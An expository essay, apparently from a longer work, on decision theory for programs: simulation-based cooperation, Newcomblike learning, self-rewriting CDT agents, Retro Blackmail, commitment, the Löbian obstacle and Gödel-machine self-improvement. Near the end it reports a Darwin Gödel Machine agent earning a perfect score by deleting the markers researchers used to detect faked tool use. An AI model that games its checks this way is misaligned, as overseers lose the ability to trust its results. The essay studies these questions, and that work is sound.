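CliqueBot is fragile, since two players who wrote the same program with different spacing would both defect. An alternative program responds to its opponent's behaviour instead of its text. It cooperates without simulating anything with a small probability ε (epsilon), and otherwise simulates its opponent's play against it and copies the result. When it meets its own copy, each simulation may start another, but eventually a run cooperates without simulating, so both copies cooperate. If ε is 5%, this takes 20 runs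 on average. A program that always defects against it wins 0.05 × $10 + 0.95 × $1 = $1.45 on average, while a program that always cooperates wins $5, however its code is written.

### Learning when rewards depend on the policy

An environment that simulates an agent responds to the agent's policy as well as its acts. In *Extending Environments to Measure Self-reflection in Reinforcement Learning*, Alexander, Castaneda and colleagues study such environments, which base their outputs on what the agent would hypothetically do. Bell and colleagues define a general version, the Newcomblike decision process. It is a Markov decision process in which rewards and transitions may also depend directly on the agent's probability of choosing each act.

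Their everyday example is a self-driving car. Suppose a company tests careful driving by having each car drive carefully on some days and aggressively on others. Other drivers don't know which day it is, so they treat the car the same way on both, and careful driving may look best. But once many cars always drive carefully, people learn to cut them off, and journeys take longer than the test suggested.

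In their version of Newcomb's problem, the program takes only the opaque box with probability *p*, and the predictor fills that box with the same probability. The opaque box holds 10 when full, and the clear box always holds 5. Taking only the opaque box is worth 10*p* on average and taking both is worth 10*p* + 5, so taking both is better by 5 whatever *p* is. But the program's average payoff is 5 + 5*p*, which is highest when it always takes only the opaque box.

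Bellman's equation fails here. The best policy has a value of 10, but given that policy, taking both boxes once has a Q-value of 15.

Bell and colleagues study standard learning programs in such an environment. These programs keep an estimate of Q for each act, update it from the rewards they receive, and increasingly choose the act with the highest estimate. Bell and colleagues prove that if such a learner settles on a policy, and its estimates become accurate for every act, that policy must be ratifiable, meaning that every act it takes is at least as good as any alternative, given the policy itself. In their version of Newcomb's problem, the only ratifiable policy is to take both boxes, so the learner either ends up winning 5 instead of 10 or never settles.

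This result follows from comparing acts while the policy stays almost the same, so no one has to program CDT into the learner. Bell and colleagues treat the policy as the agent's decision and each choice drawn from it as an act. Ratifiability is therefore another act-level test, and the learner is guaranteed to pass it if it settles on a policy.

The result depends on how the predictor works. Bell and colleagues note that in most versions of Newcomb's problem, the predictor predicts the act itself with a fixed accuracy, and the agent can't randomise in a way that surprises her. An ordinary Markov decision process can represent these versions, and a learner would find that taking one box wins far more on average and would learn to do it. The learner takes both boxes only if the predictor responds to its general tendencies, so that occasionally experimenting with taking both doesn't affect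 her prediction.

A learner that stops experimenting might also keep taking one box. Its estimates then need to be accurate only for acts it keeps taking, and a policy that always takes the same act meets this weaker condition.

In other environments, the best policy fails even the weaker condition. In one of Bell and colleagues' examples, act 1 always has a payoff 1 higher than act 2, but both payoffs fall sharply as the agent's probabilities move away from an even split. The best policy takes act 1 only 50.5% of the time, so nearly half of its acts are worse than the alternative.

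Every Newcomblike process has a ratifiable policy as long as rewards and transitions change continuously with the agent's probabilities. But learners may never reach it. In Death in Damascus, the only ratifiable policy is to go to Damascus half the time and Aleppo half the time. A learner that nearly always takes the act that looks best can't follow this policy, because whenever it favours Damascus, Death goes there and Aleppo starts to look better.

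Learners that choose through the temperature formula, as language models do, often settle on a stable policy if the temperature falls slowly enough. Bell and colleagues prove that in some environments these learners almost certainly never settle. They also tested a learner that usually takes the best-looking act in a version of rock-paper-scissors where a loss scores −10 and a win scores 1. Its opponent copied its probabilities, and the learner kept switching between moves in longer and longer cycles.

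These results leave open the possibility that a program can choose well in Newcomb-like environments. One response is to keep the act-level test and change the agent's beliefs. Cooper and colleagues start from the idea that the program may be the predictor's simulation, in which case its answer determines whether the predictor fills the box. If the program assigns this a probability of one half and its goal is for the real agent to win money, the expected gain from returning ONE is 0.5 × $1,000,000 − 0.5 × $1,000 = $499,500, so ONE is the better choice even by CDT's standard.

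This turns an environment that reads policies into one that calls the program more than once, as in the driver's problem. Cooper and colleagues show that suitable beliefs exist whenever the environment's response varies smoothly with the program's probabilities, even if the predictor doesn't run simulations. With those beliefs, the best policy always passes CDT's test, but worse policies may pass too, as in the two-call game. If the response can jump, there are cases where no reasonable way of assigning the beliefs works.

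A more direct approach is to have the learner estimate the value of whole policies. Bell and colleagues say this would avoid the problem in principle, but that it remains to be seen how practical it is. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) cites their results as a reason to evaluate policies more directly, and tests a different kind of agent on simple Newcomb-like problems. This agent keeps a range of possibilities instead of settling on one probability for each outcome, and prefers policies whose expected reward is good even in the worst case.

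CliqueBot would still be a problem for learners that evaluate whole policies. A learner could find the policy that CliqueBot follows and still win nothing, because CliqueBot would detect that the learner's code differed from its own.

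## Programs that can rewrite themselves

A program that can edit its own code can win $5 by replacing that code with a copy of CliqueBot's before the match, because CliqueBot will then cooperate. CDT, EDT, FDT and UDT all recommend this edit.

When a program rewrites its own code, the edit is an act, because it happens on one occasion and the program could have left the code alone. The edit also determines which decision procedure the program will use from then on. People adopt procedures too, but a New Year's resolution may not last, whereas an edit to code takes full effect. For a program that can rewrite itself, choosing a procedure is therefore a decision problem, and a theory of choice can be applied to it as to any other decision problem.

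### Before and after the examination

Suppose a program that follows CDT expects to meet Newcomb's predictor. At noon the program can rewrite itself so that it returns ONE. The predictor will examine its code at one o'clock, and the program will choose between the boxes at three. The rewrite can cause the predictor to fill the opaque box, so CDT values it at $990,000, compared with $11,000 for leaving the code alone. The program should therefore rewrite itself, and it should be willing to pay up to $979,000 to do so.

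Suppose instead that the offer comes at two o'clock, when the million is either already in the box or not. If the probability that it is there is *p*, the rewritten program can expect 1,000,000*p* dollars and the unchanged program 1,000,000*p* + 1,000. The rewrite costs $1,000 whatever *p* is, so by CDT the program should refuse it and even pay up to $1,000 to avoid it.

To get the million, the program has to give up CDT in the noon rewrite for later edits as well as for choosing boxes. If the new code returned ONE but still used CDT to decide whether to edit itself, it would change itself back at two o'clock to gain $1,000. The predictor, reading the code at one o'clock, would foresee this and leave the box empty.

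The blog post *Causal decision theory is unsatisfactory* claims that any sufficiently powerful intelligence built to use CDT would soon rewrite itself to stop using it. That seems right for a program that expects to meet predictors who haven't examined it yet. But it doesn't follow that the program would switch to FDT.

### What CDT turns into

In *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, Soares and Fallenstein (2015) work out what the program would switch to. In their example, a CDT program can rewrite itself at time 1. Someone copies it at time 2, each copy can rewrite itself at time 3, and the copies play a prisoner's dilemma at time 4. Each player gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the other player gets 0.

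At time 1, CDT recommends a rewrite that makes the program cooperate, because the copy will inherit the change and both will get 2. If the program doesn't make the change then, CDT recommends against the same rewrite at time 3, because one copy's edit no longer affects the other. If the other copy cooperates with probability *p*, cooperating is worth 2*p* and defecting is worth 2*p* + 1.

The program has the same preferences at both times, but its choice can affect different things at each. Soares and Fallenstein conclude that at any given time, CDT recommends becoming a program that will always do what would have been best, judged by its causal effects as of that time. Defenders of FDT call this successor "son-of-CDT". It does well in Newcomb-like problems that begin after the rewrite, but no better than CDT in problems that began before it.

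A common summary is that an agent that rewrites itself at seven in the morning will follow FDT for correlations that form after seven and CDT for correlations that formed earlier. In the 2019 thread where Garfinkel separated R_CDT from P_CDT, Rob Bensinger of MIRI illustrated how odd this would be with a voter who becomes a son-of-CDT agent at 20. She would coordinate with friends because they spent a summer discussing voting after her birthday, but not because they grew up together or had the same teachers. Bensinger saw no principled reason for this distinction. Garfinkel replied that the voter wouldn't take either kind of correlation into account, since changing only herself wouldn't cause her friends to vote.

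Who is right depends on how the correlation arises. If she and a friend read the same persuasive book after her rewrite, their votes will be correlated, but her rewrite has no effect on his vote, so CDT gave her no reason to adopt a rule that links the two. If he instead spends the summer learning to think about voting as she does, a rule that gets her to vote will get him to vote too, and CDT recommends adopting it. The date is only a rough guide to whether the other agent's choice causally depends on the rewrite. If a program rewrites itself on Monday and on Tuesday meets a predictor working from Sunday's backup, son-of-CDT will take both boxes, because the rewrite can't change the backup.

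Son-of-CDT is less of a patchwork than Bensinger suggests, because it comes from applying CDT once, to whole policies. But it still behaves strangely. If both copies in Soares and Fallenstein's example rewrite themselves at time 3, they become identical programs and know it, but still defect against each other.

### Retro Blackmail

Soares and Fallenstein use the problem of old code in a case they call Retro Blackmail. An AI system has become rich, and a researcher has a copy of its original source code. He can release a virus that will cost each of them $150 million unless the system pays him $100 million. He is honest and can predict what the system will do, and he will release the virus only if he is confident that the system will pay. After he gets the code but before he decides, the system has a chance to rewrite itself so that it will never pay. Its losses are as follows:

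| | He releases the virus | He doesn't release it |
|---|---|---|
| System keeps its code and pays if threatened | $100 million | nothing |
| System rewrites itself and refuses | $150 million | nothing |

According to CDT, the rewrite can't affect what the researcher does, because he is reading the old code. The system therefore declines the rewrite, which on this view never reduces its losses and may add $50 million to them. The researcher foresees this, releases the virus and collects his $100 million. If the system's original code would have led it to accept the rewrite, he would have foreseen that too and withheld the virus, and the system would have lost nothing. Soares and Fallenstein add that a CDT system that was sure he would predict payment would spend $49 million to avoid the rewrite.

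Rewriting itself earlier doesn't help the system, even if it does so long before the researcher obtains the code, because he will still read the original version. Meacham (2009), in *Binding and Its Consequences*, had already described a simpler case of this kind, in which Newcomb's predictor makes her prediction before the agent is born. The agent can't influence the prediction however early it commits itself, so an agent that follows CDT takes both boxes and gets only $1,000.

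Yudkowsky makes a similar argument about bargaining. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to split $10, and if the other refuses, neither gets anything. Suppose an FDT program predictably refuses any offer below $9.99 from a CDT program. A CDT program building a successor expects the same refusals whatever successor it builds, so it builds one that offers $9.99. Yudkowsky also said that a CDT system could not avoid this by replacing itself before any rival existed.

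Soares and Fallenstein use Retro Blackmail to argue that programmers can't leave decision theory to the machine. They say a system has reasons to get better at achieving its current goals, but will not by default change the standard by which it judges its options.

Unlike the system, the programmer can affect what the researcher predicts, because she writes the original code. CDT therefore recommends that she write a system that would accept the rewrite, and a causal decision theorist can agree with Soares and Fallenstein about what to build. But as an argument about which acts are right, Retro Blackmail repeats Newcomb's problem, with the choice about the rewrite replacing the choice of boxes. Someone who already thinks it rational to take both boxes has no new reason to think that declining the rewrite is a mistake.

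### Does a theory that replaces itself refute itself?

According to Demski's coherence thesis, it counts against CDT that it would recommend switching to another procedure. Bensinger made related complaints in the 2019 thread. He said that CDT doesn't endorse itself and that, unlike FDT, it needs the ability to self-modify to do well by its own standard. He added that the successor CDT recommends is inelegant and still loses money in cases like Retro Blackmail. He also argued that agents that take acts they know they will regret can lose any amount of value to people who exploit this.

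Another argument in the thread was that anyone who adopts son-of-CDT has already abandoned Don't Make Things Worse, the principle that made CDT appealing, and might as well adopt UDT. But adopting a procedure doesn't require accepting a criterion. Someone who believes R_CDT can install son-of-CDT and still think that any act that violates the principle is a mistake.

Garfinkel conceded that self-effacement is some intuitive evidence against R_CDT. He gave it little weight because philosophers don't usually think self-effacement refutes utilitarianism. He also doubted that a criterion's truth has much to do with the elegance of the procedure it recommends.

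FDT would also replace itself in some situations, which is a further problem for the inference. An FDT program about to meet CliqueBot should overwrite itself with CliqueBot's code, and nobody would conclude from this that FDT is false. Defenders of FDT can set CliqueBot aside as unfair. On problems that reward only actual or predicted choices, UDT always recommends itself. This is hardly surprising, since the best procedure for such problems is one with the best policy, and under UDT, agents should act on the best policy. Causal decision theorists deny that agents should choose acts in that way, so they need not accept the test.

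Philosophers have discussed tests of this kind since at least 1982, when Brian Skyrms asked which decision rules are "self-recommending". Meacham defines the idea using a comprehensive strategy, which assigns an act to every decision problem an agent could face. A rule is self-recommending if the strategies its followers would carry out are among those the rule ranks highest.

Meacham excludes some cases where failing the test would not be the rule's fault. Someone who knows she will forget how a coin landed may prefer always betting on heads to trusting her later judgment. Someone else may expect her values to change. A recovering alcoholic may do best to stay away from a bar, even though the best strategy would be to go there and not drink. She may fail to do what her rule recommends, but a program whose code works normally can't fail in this way. A program that rewrites itself could still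 lose information or change its goals.

Even with these exclusions, CDT and EDT both fail the test, which counts against them if the test is a good one. When both of Newcomb's boxes are transparent, a follower of EDT takes both and usually gets $1,000. Before seeing the boxes, the same follower would prefer a rule of always taking only one, since people with that rule usually get $1 million.

One participant in the 2019 thread wondered whether any criterion could satisfy all our intuitions about rationality, and compared the problem with Arrow's theorem, which shows that no voting system can have every property people want. He asked what was left to disagree about if everyone agrees that CDT never makes things worse and that UDT is better as a general policy. Garfinkel replied that when two expected properties of something conflict, it is often natural to give up one and keep believing that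 the thing exists. For example, someone who realises that a politician can't be both incompetent and the mastermind of a successful plot still believes that the politician exists. The participant wasn't persuaded, because nobody doubts that the politician exists, whereas he was asking whether there is a single correct criterion at all.

### The ability to bind oneself

Supporters of CDT can also blame bad results on an agent's inability to commit itself. Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne defended standard decision theory this way in 2004, using a case called Satan's Apple. Satan cuts an apple into infinitely many pieces, each half the size of the one before, and offers them to Eve one at a time, faster and faster, finishing in two minutes. Each piece is worth its size to her, so the whole apple is worth 1. If she takes infinitely many pieces, she will be expelled from Eden, a loss of 10 for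 her.

Eve can reason about each piece separately. Taking any one piece won't change whether she takes infinitely many others, and it adds a little to her total, so she should take it. If she reasons this way every time, she takes them all and ends up with 1 − 10 = −9. If she could bind herself at the start, she would commit to taking some large finite number of pieces and stay in Eden with most of the apple.

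This defence relies on what Meacham calls the Binding Principle, under which bad results don't count against a theory if they arise only for agents who can't bind themselves. Applied to programs, the principle would excuse CDT for any loss that a rewrite could have prevented.

Meacham rejects the principle because an agent that can bind itself has extra options, and so faces a different problem. Doing well in that problem doesn't excuse doing badly in the original one. He accepts a weaker principle, that a theory is not at fault if no theory could avoid the bad result without binding. But this doesn't help CDT, because other theories do avoid such results without binding.

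His example is committal decision theory. It ranks comprehensive strategies by the agent's *initial* probabilities and utilities, and requires the agent to take the act that the best strategy assigns to its present situation. The agent therefore does what it would have bound itself to do, without needing special willpower or a prior plan. The theory is close to UDT, and a program could follow it without editing its own code.

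The Binding Principle would also help EDT more than CDT. Meacham describes a case from Arntzenius in which the Yankees have a 90% chance of winning each of ten games against the Red Sox. A bet on the Yankees wins $1 or loses $2, and a bet on the Red Sox wins $2 or loses $1. Before each bet, an infallible predictor tells the agent whether she will win it. A follower of CDT ignores the prediction and bets on the Yankees, making $7 on average over the series. A follower of EDT bets on the Red Sox every time and loses $7 on average, because if she is told she will win, she prefers winning $2 to winning $1, and if she is told she will lose, she prefers losing $1 to losing $2.

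If she could bind herself before hearing the predictions, she would bet on the Yankees and do as well as the follower of CDT. But binding can't help the follower of CDT in Newcomb's problem when the predictor makes the prediction before the agent exists.

Meacham counts these failures against CDT and EDT but doesn't consider them decisive, because committal decision theory also has counterintuitive results. For instance, it recommends that the alcoholic go to the bar even if she believes she will probably drink. His argument shows that the ability to rewrite code doesn't excuse a theory's failures, but it doesn't show that a theory must be false if it would recommend a rewrite.

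### Sticking to a plan

An agent might also be able to follow through on a plan without binding itself. Andreou's *Commitment and Resoluteness in Rational Choice* describes resoluteness as a willingness to stick to a plan even when one believes it conflicts with one's present preferences. Some philosophers defend resoluteness by arguing that it can be rational not to reconsider a plan. Others evaluate ways of deliberating instead of individual acts, and argue that if a way of deliberating is beneficial, it is rational to act as it requires. If they are right, Andreou suggests, giving something up to make a commitment binding may be needlessly roundabout, because a rational agent could resolve to do something and then do it.

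According to Schwarz, people who bind themselves to one-boxing turn their future selves into automatons that carry out the plan without deciding anything. That describes a successor whose only line is `return ONE`. But a CDT program could also build a successor that works out at three o'clock which policy was best at noon, and returns ONE because of the result. This successor would still compare options, though not by the effects they would have at three o'clock.

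Andreou also suggests a way to remove the apparent conflict between evaluating acts and evaluating procedures. Each can be evaluated as a whole or through time, and she argues that the best alternatives agree as long as both are evaluated the same way.

For the program that expects to meet Newcomb's predictor, the apparent conflict between right acts and good procedures comes from comparing a procedure as a whole with an act at a single time. Taken as a whole, accepting the rewrite and then taking one box earns $990,000, and so does the procedure that leads to it. At two o'clock, returning TWO is worth $1,000 more than returning ONE, and code that returns TWO is worth more than code that returns ONE by the same amount. The agent at three o'clock still needs to know which evaluation should guide its choice, because taking one box is better on the first and taking both is better on the second.

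### FDT as a theory of commitment

In *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as "commitment theory"* (July 2026), Schmied proposes a way for supporters of CDT to follow FDT's advice without accepting FDT's account of rationality. He starts from the common view that, before any threat arrives, it is good to commit to refusing blackmail. He suggests making a single "great commitment" now to do whatever it would have been good to commit to in advance.

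Schmied says this leads to the same practical recommendations as FDT. In Bomb, someone who has made the great commitment takes the box with the bomb out of loyalty to their past self, and can admit that the choice is irrational. Decision theory then studies which choices are rational, while commitment theory studies how "we should force our future selves to be irrational."

Wei Dai objected that this gives up the dispute over what "rational" means, which he considered more important than persuading people to follow FDT's recommendations. Until someone had ruled out the simpler account that agents should always do what is rational, he didn't want to concede that they should make themselves irrational.

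Schmied answered that starting with smaller claims and leaving the deepest disagreements for later can help a conversation. He also suggested saying that rationality has two parts, one concerned with decisions and one with commitments. Dai worried that even this might win supporters in the short run but cause more confusion later. Schmied treats the proposal only as a starting point for the metaphysical arguments in his series *Decision theory and metaphysics*.

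A commitment made now can be good by one's present standards only if it can still make a difference, which is another difficulty for Schmied's claim that the great commitment is "tautologically good". Suppose a predictor tosses a fair coin. If it lands tails, she asks the program for $100. If it lands heads, she pays the program $10,000 if it would have handed over the $100 after tails. Before the toss, committing to pay is worth 0.5 × $10,000 − 0.5 × $100 = $4,950 on average. A CDT program that first considers the commitment after seeing tails has nothing to gain from it. A UDT program would still pay, because it uses the probabilities from before the toss.

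Yudkowsky raised a related objection, that a CDT agent making the great commitment becomes son-of-CDT, not FDT. Schmied accepts that these differ but thinks the difference hardly matters for people, because nobody has predicted people's earlier selves accurately enough. This is less reassuring for programs, because developers keep old versions of their code, and anyone with a copy can run it to make the kind of prediction that causes the problem.

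### Approving a successor that can surprise its builder

The program that rewrites itself to return ONE can predict exactly what its successor will do. But a program's reason for building a successor is often that the successor will find better acts than it can. A chess player who could predict every move of a stronger opponent would be just as strong. Similarly, a program can't expect to predict each act of a more capable successor, so it has to judge the successor's procedure.

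In *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI, and the Löbian Obstacle* (2013), Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff showed that this is surprisingly hard for programs that rely on proof. Suppose that program A takes an act only if formal system T proves that the act is safe. A wants to build a faster program, B, that follows the same rule with the same system. It seems that A should approve, since B is as careful as A and has more time to think. But consider what A has to prove:

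1. A knows B's code, so T can prove that if B takes an act, T has a proof that the act is safe.
2. To approve B, A needs to get from "T has a proof that the act is safe" to "the act is safe".
3. A doesn't know which act B will find, so it needs this step for every act that B might take.
4. By Löb's theorem, T can prove "if T has a proof that this act is safe, then it is safe" only for acts that it can prove to be safe anyway.
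5. A therefore can't approve B's rule in general. It would have to check B's acts one by one, which is the work it wanted B to do.

Adding the assumption that T's proofs are correct gives a stronger system, T+. If A uses T+, it can approve a successor that uses T, but not one that uses T+, because the same problem arises again. Each successor must use a weaker system than its builder, so a program that starts with only a few such assumptions uses them up after a few rewrites. A program that never changes its code has a similar difficulty, since it can't prove in general that its own later acts will be safe.

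Yudkowsky and Herreshoff found technical ways around the obstacle in simple settings, but they thought these only partly solved the problem. They left open how a self-modifying program that reasons with probabilities should decide. In *Vingean Reflection* (2015), Fallenstein and Soares explain why the general problem matters. A program that can't predict what its successor will do has to reason abstractly about the successor's behaviour, and the obstacle blocks the most natural way to do this.

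A can't list B's acts, so it has to judge B's whole procedure. But it is trying to prove that every act B takes will be safe, so its judgment of the procedure depends on a standard for acts.

### Proof and testing

Jürgen Schmidhuber's *Gödel Machines* (2003) describes a program that can rewrite itself. The program contains a description of its own hardware and code, axioms about its environment, and a measure of utility. While one part of the program works on its task, another searches for a proof that making a particular rewrite now has higher expected utility than continuing to search for a better one. The program rewrites itself only after finding such a proof.

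The result of this rule depends on how the axioms define expected utility, so the rule doesn't favour any of the rival theories of choice. If the axioms define it as CDT does, the machine can prove that a rewrite that returns ONE is good at noon and bad at two o'clock. The rule also faces Löb's obstacle. If the new code will keep making rewrites based on its own proofs, the machine needs some reason to trust those proofs.

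The *Darwin Gödel Machine* (2025), by Jenny Zhang, Shengran Hu and colleagues, replaces the proofs with tests, since proving that most changes are beneficial is impossible in practice. It starts with one coding agent built on a language model. It repeatedly picks an agent from its archive, has it modify its own code, and tests the result on programming tasks. It archives agents that still work even if they score worse than their predecessors, because a weaker agent may lead to a better one later. The modifications change the agent's tools and ways of working, but not the language model's weights. The best agent's score rose from 20% to 50% on SWE-bench, a set of real software problems, and from 14.2% to 30.7% on Polyglot, which covers several programming languages.

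Testing avoids the need for a proof about every possible act, but it covers only a sample of acts. A modification can also improve the score without improving the work. In one experiment, researchers tried to stop agents from pretending to have used their tools. One agent got a perfect score by removing the markers the researchers used to detect the pretence.

Researchers have also found that agents that do well on programming tasks don't always produce the best descendants. The *Huxley-Gödel Machine* (2025), a later system by Schmidhuber and colleagues, therefore judges an agent partly by how well its descendants perform. A rewrite can then be a good choice even if the new program is no better at the task, provided that it goes on to make better rewrites.

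### The rewrite as an act

A program that rewrites itself chooses a procedure directly, but that choice still has to be judged, so self-modification does not favour the one-standard view. In Retro Blackmail, CDT recommends declining the rewrite and FDT recommends accepting it, just as they disagree about how many boxes to take in Newcomb's problem. Both theories evaluate the rewrite as something the program does at a particular time, when it could have left its code alone.

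A supporter of the one-standard view can reply that the original code produces the decision to rewrite, so the decision gets the same grade as that code. But if a programmer wrote the code, her decision to write it was also an act, and she is not identical to the program. The reply also raises a problem for anyone who thinks that an agent is its algorithm, because on that view a program that replaces its algorithm creates a different agent and stops existing.
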